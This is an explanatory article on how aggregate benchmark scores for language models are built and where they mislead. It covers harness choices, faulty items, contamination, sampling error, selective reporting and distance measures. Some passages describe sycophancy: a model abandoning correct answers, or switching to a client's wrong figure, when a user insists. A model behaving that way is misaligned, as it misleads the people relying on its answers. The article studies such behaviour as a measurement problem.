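# Aggregate Benchmark Scores as a Guide to the Capability, Similarity and Behaviour of Language Models

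## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Nobody can read enough of a model's output to judge it overall, so people test models by giving them the same questions and counting the right answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Most published comparisons use several benchmarks, and many combine the results into a single number per model.

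People take a benchmark score to show how capable a model is, how closely it resembles another model, and how it will behave when it is used.

### From one answer to one number

An imaginary maths benchmark contains this item: "A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 15%, then cuts the new price by 10%. What does the coat cost now?"

Software called the *harness*, which includes the prompts, tools and scoring code, adds instructions to the question before the model receives it (work step by step, put the final amount alone on the last line). It also limits the length of the reply and sets whether the model may use a calculator. The model writes out its working and ends with 61.20. The harness compares the last line with the answer key, finds a match and records a mark of 1. A model that adds the two discounts together and replies 60 gets 0. A refusal also gets 0, as does "sixty-one pounds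 twenty" if the scoring code is strict, so the mark does not distinguish between these replies.

Other items need different marking methods. For a coding task, the harness runs the model's program against a set of tests. A second language model often marks long written answers, either by checking them against a list of points or by choosing the better of two answers.

A benchmark score is usually the average mark across all items. A model that gets 160 of 200 maths items right scores 80%. The model may answer the same item differently on another run, so testers sometimes give it each item several times and average over all the attempts. An item that the model gets right on three attempts out of five then counts as 0.6.

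Now suppose three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each take three benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Facts | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Birch | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Cedar | 78 | 58 | 68 | 68 |

A model's *score vector* is the list of its scores in a fixed order, so Ash's is (80, 60, 70). An index turns the vector into one number by giving each benchmark a weight and adding up:

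index = w₁ × maths + w₂ × coding + w₃ × facts, where the weights sum to 1.

With equal weights, Ash and Birch tie at 70, although Ash is much better at maths and Birch at coding. If coding counts for half the score and the other two subjects for a quarter each, Birch rises to 72.5 and Ash drops to 67.5, even though neither model has changed. The new weights reflect a judgement that coding matters more.

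A current example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a benchmarking firm. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the recipe for version 5.0.1, which combines nine benchmarks in four categories of equal weight:

| Category (25% each) | Benchmarks and weights | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Tasks from business projects, office-software workflows, questions about long documents |
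| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | Changes to open-source software, tasks at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% | Scientific tasks at a command line, problems with numerical or symbolic answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Open questions of knowledge and reasoning |

Most of these produce a score between 0 and 100%. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, which is calculated from many one-against-one comparisons and has no fixed maximum. Before averaging, the firm *normalises* this rating, which means putting it on the same scale as the other scores. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model with a rating of 1,500 therefore gets 0.5, which adds 7.5 of a possible 15 points to its index.

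The index's benchmarks and weights change often. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 4.1, which dropped one benchmark, upgraded three and changed the weights, so an index value means little without its version number. Anyone who wants more detail than a single number can combine the benchmarks within each category and keep the category scores separate. Raschka, for instance, divides each benchmark's weight by its category's 25% share to get four category scores per model. The coding score is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench.

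### Three claims about the same numbers

Suppose an accountancy firm uses Ash and is considering a switch to Cedar, which costs less and scores within two points of Ash on every benchmark in the first table. The firm might infer any of three things from the scores. Cedar may be about as *capable* as Ash. It may be *like* Ash, giving similar answers and making similar mistakes. Or it may *behave* in the firm's office as the firm would expect from its scores, both in how much of the work it gets right and in how it conducts itself. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

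Cedar may be as good as Ash at maths, coding and facts. But the two are not much alike, because Ash makes mistakes with percentages and Cedar with dates. When a client insists on a wrong figure, Ash repeats the right one, while Cedar switches to the client's. The firm would not have expected this from any score in the table.

Cedar may instead be a lightly retrained copy of Ash that gives the same answers, including the same mistakes, and writes in the same way. Both models' training data may also have included the maths benchmark, a problem called *contamination*. The two models would then be as alike as their scores suggest, but both would be worse at maths than scores of 80 and 78 imply, and both would do badly on the firm's own accounts.

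Or the harness may not have given either model a calculator. With a calculator, Cedar would get 99% of the maths items right and Ash only 85%, so their nearly equal scores are a poor guide to what each can do. But the firm, like the harness, runs the models without a calculator. On the firm's problems, which are much like those in the benchmark, Ash gets about 80% right and Cedar about 78%, so the benchmark scores predict the firm's results well. The two models still fail on different problems and write very differently.

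### Capability and propensity

The example of the client with the wrong figure illustrates the distinction between *capability* and *propensity*, which is used throughout AI testing. Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well and it tries. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Trying need not involve will or effort. The condition rules out cases where the output was never an attempt at the task, such as a refusal. The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A benchmark records performance, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the competence or that a poorly worded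 prompt failed to bring it out.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, illustrate propensity with a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Its coding skill and its restraint need separate tests, because measuring one would not reveal the other. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the more everyday example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It could always find the best allocation, and does when those factors are absent, but the bias leads to a worse one when they are present.

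One set of questions can measure both capability and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) takes 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The share that a model answers correctly measures its capability. In a second turn, the user insists that another option is right, and the share of correct answers that the model then abandons measures its sycophancy.

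Many ordinary measures mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. Grey and Segerie point out that a truthful answer requires both knowing the facts and tending to report them honestly, so a model can become more truthful just by learning more. Similarly, five of the hundred points in the Artificial Analysis index reward a low rate of hallucination (made-up answers), and that rate depends partly on whether a model guesses or admits ignorance.

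The two also have different mathematical shapes. For capability, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a standard formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics that models how test takers fare on single items:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance of success never falls as capability rises. It is one half when capability equals difficulty and, with a = 1, about 88% when capability is two units above difficulty.

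With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A is a factor that brings the peak up to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, which are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. A very cautious model takes the certain 10 dollars, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of 500. Only a model between these extremes picks the 50% chance of 30, which has the best average. Propensities are therefore poorly suited to a leaderboard, where a higher number is always better.

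### Construct validity and predictive validity

Nobody can observe mathematical ability or honesty directly, in a person or in a model. Psychologists call such traits *constructs*, and they have spent decades studying how to tell whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The degree to which it does so is its *construct validity*. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the formal statement of this idea to Cronbach and Meehl. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that users care whether a model can do mathematics, rather than how it does on one particular maths benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

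Two classic tests of whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to are convergent and discriminant validity. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same trait agree. MATH and FrontierMath are both mathematics benchmarks, so a model that does better than most on one should do better than most on the other. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits correlate less strongly. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with FrontierMath scores, then, as Kearns argues, it would be hard to say that either maths benchmark measured mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

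Both tests come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, who also warned that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so scores can agree because of the method alone. They illustrated this with a table of made-up correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is higher the more closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In their table, one trait measured in two different ways gives a correlation of 0.57, and two different traits measured in the same way give 0.51, which is nearly as high. When both the trait and the method differ, the correlation is only 0.22. The shared method accounts for the difference between 0.51 and 0.22. Similarly, a law benchmark and a chemistry benchmark might agree partly because both are multiple choice and some models handle that format better than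 others.

Psychologists traditionally check a new test against an older, well-established one. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any language model benchmarks are established enough to serve this purpose. They add that two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one of them is bad, or because each defines reasoning in a different but defensible way. The review of 445 benchmarks cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) examined how often benchmark makers define the traits they set out to measure.

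*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts a separate outcome that matters. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines that outcome as performance in real-world deployment. Checking it requires evidence from outside the test, so the accountancy firm would have to record Cedar's errors over some months of real work and compare them with what it had predicted from the benchmark score.

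A test can have predictive validity without much construct validity. Scores on a trivia quiz might predict how well models answer customers' letters because bigger models do better at both, even though trivia has little to do with letters. So the claim about capability needs evidence of construct validity, the claim about deployment needs evidence of predictive validity, and the claim that two models are alike needs a comparison of their answers.

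### Who relies on the scores

Buyers use aggregate scores to draw up a shortlist, and Desai and colleagues say that benchmark results shape decisions about adoption and research priorities. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) observes that the companies that build language models routinely run them on standard knowledge tests. Software developers who build products on other companies' models have to choose one. Artificial Analysis (2026) says its index is for developers, but cautions that it may not apply directly to every use.

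Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which can be evaluated with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark score can therefore help determine a company's legal duties.

Any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Forecasters want a measure that lasts longer, so they turn to composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

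Researchers use benchmark scores to choose which models to compare. To study how a difference in propensity affects results, they look for models with similar capabilities, so that capability cannot explain a difference in results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make comparisons of this kind. A researcher who chooses the models by benchmark scores alone assumes that models with similar scores are also similar in whatever else could affect the results.

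## How the test procedure changes the score

Two testers can give the same model the same benchmark and report different scores. Anyone comparing the models Ash and Cedar therefore needs to know how much of the gap between their scores comes from the models and how much from the testing. Choices in the test procedure can change a score by a fraction of a point to more than thirty points.

### Answer extraction

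The harness extracts the final answer from a model's working using a filter, which is a rule such as "take the number on the last line". If the model ends with a sentence the rule does not allow for, the harness extracts the wrong text, or none, and marks a correct answer as wrong.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found that changing only the filter raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 0.232 to 0.566. The model's output was identical in both cases, so the 33-point difference came entirely from the scoring. This was one model on one task, and Singh calls the work exploratory, so the result shows that the effect can be very large but not how large it usually is. Singh also tried five changes of harness settings on one small model. Each changed the marks on roughly as many items as compressing the model did (0.84 to 1.59 times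 as many).

Strict filters lower scores, but loose ones can raise them. For example, a rule that looks for 61.20 anywhere in the reply would give a mark to a reply that mentions 61.20 but gives 60 as its final answer. Testers who keep the replies can easily check for both problems by marking them again with a different rule or having people read a sample. Because the replies are the same, any change in the score must come from the marking.

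### Prompt format

The harness also sets the wording of the instructions and whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers. These details seemed very important in earlier research. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which switching from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

Hua and colleagues tested whether the models or the marking caused scores to vary with the wording of the prompt. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each, and marked the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple choice compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without reading a written reply. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation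 of 0.28. When a second language model judged written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings that different prompts produced rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Average accuracy also rose, so most of the rigid method's errors had been correct answers it failed to credit. If several benchmarks use the same rigid format, a model that handles it badly loses marks on all of them. This also affects how strongly the benchmarks correlate. A fixed rule can still work well. The one used on the MATH benchmark recognised equivalent expressions and gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

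The wording still changed some answers, though the changes largely cancel out in the average score. When people checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, the answers to the 12 prompts were either all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Small changes in score can reorder models that are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. Some moved by up to seven places on the overall score, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to pass several models in the middle of the table. The top and bottom groups stayed apart under every prompt. Averaging the metrics also made the ranking slightly more stable. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order, was 0.68 for the overall score and 0.62 for the typical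 single metric. Running several prompts and publishing the spread would show readers which places in a ranking are stable.

### Tools, reasoning effort and computing power

Many newer benchmarks test models as agents, which work through a task in steps. To make this possible, the harness includes a *scaffold*, a loop of prompts and tools for actions such as reading files and running commands. One well-known example, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its repaired code passes tests that the model has not seen.

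Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, collected scores for the same models with different scaffolds:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) | 24.6 |

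A good scaffold raises scores and an unfamiliar one lowers them, by different amounts for different models. In Brand and Denain's own runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each failure counted as a failed task. Developers train their models with particular tools in mind, so a scaffold that suits one company's model may lower the score of another's.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually helps with hard tasks, but it also uses more of the permitted output length. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed other faults, most of the remaining errors were refusals and runs that exceeded this limit. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools hold the effort constant or adjust it in ways that an evaluator cannot correct, which is one reason to treat a score as a result of the model and the agent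 tool together.

The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six resource settings, with the same Claude model and harness. Under the strictest limit, infrastructure problems caused 5.8% of tasks to fail, often because the system shut down a program that briefly used too much memory. With no limit, infrastructure failures fell to 0.5% of tasks, and the overall score was 6 points higher.

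Only part of that gain came from preventing crashes. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but did not clearly raise the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent began to solve tasks with methods that needed more resources. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the necessary maths themselves, so the limit affects which model looks better.

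Anthropic advises scepticism about score gaps of less than 3 points on such tests unless the setups are documented and match. Researchers can detect these effects by changing one setting at a time and examining why runs failed. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, the version included in the Artificial Analysis index.

### Faulty items

An item is faulty if its answer key is wrong, its question is ambiguous, or its tests check for the wrong thing. Most faults lower scores because the harness rejects correct answers, but tests that check too little raise scores by accepting wrong ones.

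OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and abandoned both. The first was SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks reviewed. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not mention.

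About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of tasks were faulty, after checking 40 that five leading systems had all failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

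OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed the same tasks in parallel, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

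The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark, because only 70% of the tasks are sound. Some of these passes occur because the tests check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly or seen the solution before.

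Expert review is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses patterns in models' answers to decide which items to check first. If a benchmark measures a single ability, strong models should do better than weak ones on each item. An item that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong may have the wrong answer in the key. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items proved to be faulty. The method assumes a single ability, so it could also flag an item that tests something different.

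### Contamination

A model scores higher if it has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

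OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. When given only a task's ID number, Google's model recited details of the task and its solution. Such knowledge is especially useful when a task is faulty, because it fills in what the description leaves out.

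Researchers can question a model to find out whether it remembers a test item, but they need its training data to find out how common such items are, and most companies keep that data private. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data from Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, which are training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The usual filters look for matching text and miss most of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% of those and less than 1% of the MBPP ones.

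Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They mixed these into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common semantic duplicates are in practice. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points, so the models had learned something about this kind of item and had not just memorised answers.

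In a separate experiment with a heavier dose, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, while scores on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat. That comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective stories. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR itself in the Olmo data, so the 10 to 11 points show how much contamination could raise a score, but don't estimate how inflated published MuSR scores are.

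A comparison between models can be valid even if contamination has inflated their scores. If every model gained 10 points, the ranking would still be correct. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites research in which contamination affected some models more than others but did not necessarily change their order. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when two models have similar scores and only one has benefited from contamination.

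*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) deletes parts of benchmark problems, rewrites them and adds noise to check whether models were trained on the originals. A model that still finds the answer without information it needs was probably trained on the problem. Many models showed suspicious results, but to different degrees, so two models with similar scores may not deserve the same confidence.

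### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that it could have asked. Suppose a model would get a share p of all such questions right, and the benchmark has n of them, chosen at random. The mark on one item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Squaring a 1 or a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the mean of the squared mark is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). For independent items the variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

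variance of the score = p(1 − p)/n

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model at 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Benchmark | Items | 95% margin on one score | Smallest readable gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | ±2.2 points | 3.1 points |
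| MMLU | 14,042 | ±0.7 points | 0.9 points |

The values in the last column are larger because both scores have an error. They equal the margin multiplied by √2, which assumes that the two errors are independent. When both models answer the same items, a paired test, which compares them item by item, can often detect a smaller gap. Without a paired test, the two-point gap between Ash and Cedar can't be distinguished from chance on a benchmark of 500 items, and it would take about 3,100 items to do so.

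The formula can also understate the uncertainty in a score, because related items are not independent. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, Django, so a model that handles Django code well gains on many tasks at once.

An index made from thousands of items can still be imprecise if one of its benchmarks is small. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an equal-weight average of GSM8K and MMLU, in which GSM8K supplied 9% of the items but 91% of the variance.

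They also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. Among 394 pairs of models from different developers that were next to each other in the ranking, only three had a gap large enough to pass an ordinary significance test, even though the test accounted for both models answering the same questions. The median gap was about a sixth of its standard error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

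Part of the sampling error comes from differences between runs of the same model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models with two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run one picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Small differences early in a run grew into different approaches to the task. Averaging over several runs reduces this error, but not the error that comes from having only 500 tasks.

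### Selective reporting

Sampling error raises a score as often as it lowers it. But if a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the published score will tend to be too high, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. For k equally good versions, the expected excess is

excess = s × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

Here s is the standard error of each score, ρ is the correlation between the versions' errors, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 draws and 2.0 for 27. At 80% accuracy on 500 items, the best of 27 unrelated versions would score about 3.6 points too high. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this excess. Yang and Chen found a median correlation of 0.71 between scores in 12 families of related models, which would reduce the excess to about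 1.9 points.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies and the votes determine each model's rating. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies do this and publish only the score they preferred.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their models to see how much luck could affect the rating. The copies got 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the test with identical copies does not depend on anyone's opinion of the site's policies.

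Singh and colleagues detected the private versions by collecting a sample of the site's comparisons over several months. Most leaderboards offer no such evidence because the discarded scores never appear. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts it would take for a published lead to no longer be statistically significant. The leader on the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard passed the ordinary significance test, but its lead would not be significant if the model were the best of 27 versions with a correlation of 0.56. This calculation does not show that the developer tested more than one version.

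### One operator with one harness

Many of these problems shrink when one organisation tests every model in the same way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes such a setup. Each model gets a similar prompt, a standard set of tools and the same generous limits on how much text it can process. The test environment has no internet access and no record of later changes to the code, so an agent cannot look up the human solution. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest do not run reliably on its computers. Differences between testers in answer extraction, prompt wording and computing power then no longer affect comparisons between models, and developers cannot choose which of Epoch's runs to publish.

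Developers' own figures are often sound, at least on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with its own results for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most agreed closely, and systematic overstatement was rare. Among the exceptions was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI averaged 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because testers often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. The Decoder reports that even standard testing packages use different prompts and temperatures for GPQA Diamond.

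A common harness does not fix faulty items, contamination or the small number of questions. It also does not stop a developer from trying many versions on a public benchmark and releasing the one that does best. A common harness can also favour some models over others. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in its developer's own test, so a ranking based on Epoch's tools would have greatly understated what it could do with a better scaffold. Epoch now also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

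The operator also changes its own harness over time. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and text limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart, because a model tested before the upgrade would look worse than an equally good one tested afterwards.

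## Turning scores into vectors and distances

The score vectors of Ash, (80, 60, 70), and Cedar, (78, 58, 68), look close together. To measure how close they are, an analyst has to put the scores on a common scale, choose a distance formula, and decide how to handle missing scores. These choices can change which model is nearest to another, even with the same scores.

### Common scales

A score of 80% indicates more capability on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, so analysts usually normalise scores before combining or comparing them. In these formulas, s is a score between 0 and 1, and the pool is the set of models being compared.

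| Normalisation | Formula | What the result depends on besides s |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | (s − c)/(1 − c) | c, the score from random guessing |
| Min-max scaling | (s − low)/(high − low) | The two limits |
| z-score | (s − mean)/SD | The pool's mean and standard deviation |
| Logit | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Nothing, except at 0 and 1 |
| Rank | Position of s in the pool | The other models in the pool |

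Random guessing scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions but close to 0 on open-ended ones. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company therefore switched its Open LLM Leaderboard to scores corrected for guessing. On a two-option benchmark, a raw score of 50 became 0, and 100 stayed at 100.

The correction doesn't change the order of models on a single benchmark, unless it sets scores below chance to 0, but it can change the order of their averages. Suppose model A scores 90 on a two-option benchmark and 40 on an open-answer one, while model B scores 80 and 52. B has the higher raw average, 66 to 65. After correction, A leads 60 to 56, because the correction doubles the gap on the two-option benchmark and leaves the gap on the open-answer one unchanged.

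Normalization also needs the right value of c, the chance score. The leaderboard used 1/10 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options. The true chance score is therefore between 10.2% and 14.0%, so using 1/10 makes the normalized score of a model with a raw 50% at most 2.6 points too high.

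Correction for guessing and the step that puts Elo ratings into the Artificial Analysis index both use min-max scaling with fixed limits. Some analysts instead take the limits from the models being compared, giving the best model 1 and the worst 0. One very weak model then leaves all the others with scores close together near 1.

The z-score has the same weakness. It counts how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the pool's mean. If four models score 90, 80, 70 and 60, the standard deviation is 11.2, and the top two are 10/11.2 = 0.89 standard deviations apart. Adding two models that score 20 and 10 raises the standard deviation to 29.9 and shrinks the same gap to 0.33.

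When the models in a pool have similar scores, z-scores magnify noise. Four models scoring 96.5, 96, 95.5 and 95 get the same z-scores as four scoring 90, 80, 70 and 60. But on GSM8K, which has 1,319 items, half a point is about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce the gaps in the first group.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It spreads out scores near 0 and 100%, where raw scores bunch up. It rises by 0.04 between 50% and 51%, but by 0.70, about 18 times as much, between 98% and 99%. The rationale is that going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only one error in fifty.

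An easy benchmark can therefore outweigh a hard one. If two models score 98% and 99% on the easy benchmark and 60% and 50% on the hard one, their logits differ by 0.70 on the first and 0.41 on the second. If the easy benchmark has 500 items, the 0.70 gap comes from five answers, and a few faulty items could account for it. The logit of 100% is infinite, so analysts cap scores before converting them. A cap of 99% gives a logit of 4.6, and a cap of 99.9% gives 6.9.

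Ranks avoid this by keeping only the order of the models. Scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60 get the same ranks as 90, 89, 88 and 10. In a crowded middle group, a tiny change in score can move a model several places, as happened with the German public-sector benchmark. Ranks also depend on which models companies release. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines a company that releases a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one. Progress measured by rank would then look a hundred times as fast.

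Lewis argues more broadly that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much. Converting scores to logits does not solve this, because it means assuming that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability, and other S-shaped curves can fit the same data just as well. The objection matters more for distances than for rankings, because distances are calculated entirely from the sizes of the gaps between scores.

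The choice of scale makes little difference when predicting scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tried seven transformations. The best results with the logit, ranks and the probit (a curve much like the logit, based on the normal distribution) had median errors between 4.62 and 4.66 points. Running an analysis with both scores and ranks is a sensible check. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) did this for a new Italian model, which placed above the other Italian models and below GPT-5 nano both times.

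### Three ways to measure distance

For two models with scores xᵢ and yᵢ on benchmark i:

Euclidean distance = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

cosine distance = 1 − Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

correlation distance = 1 − r

The fraction in the second formula is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The r in the third is the correlation between the models' scores, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each model's average from its scores. Any gap in scores increases the Euclidean distance. Multiplying all of one model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the cosine distance. Neither that nor adding the same number of points to all of one model's scores changes the correlation distance.

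Take three models with scores A = (90, 60, 30), B = (60, 40, 20) and C = (80, 50, 50):

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 37.4 | 24.5 | C |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.98 | B |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 | B |
| Cosine similarity of z-scores | −0.76 | −0.03 | C |

B scores exactly two-thirds of what A does on every benchmark, so it has the same profile at a lower level. That makes it A's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but a buyer who replaced A with B would lose 30 points on the first benchmark. The last row uses the same formula as the second, but applies it to z-scores calculated across the three models. A is above average on two benchmarks and B is below average on all of them, so their vectors now point in largely opposite directions.

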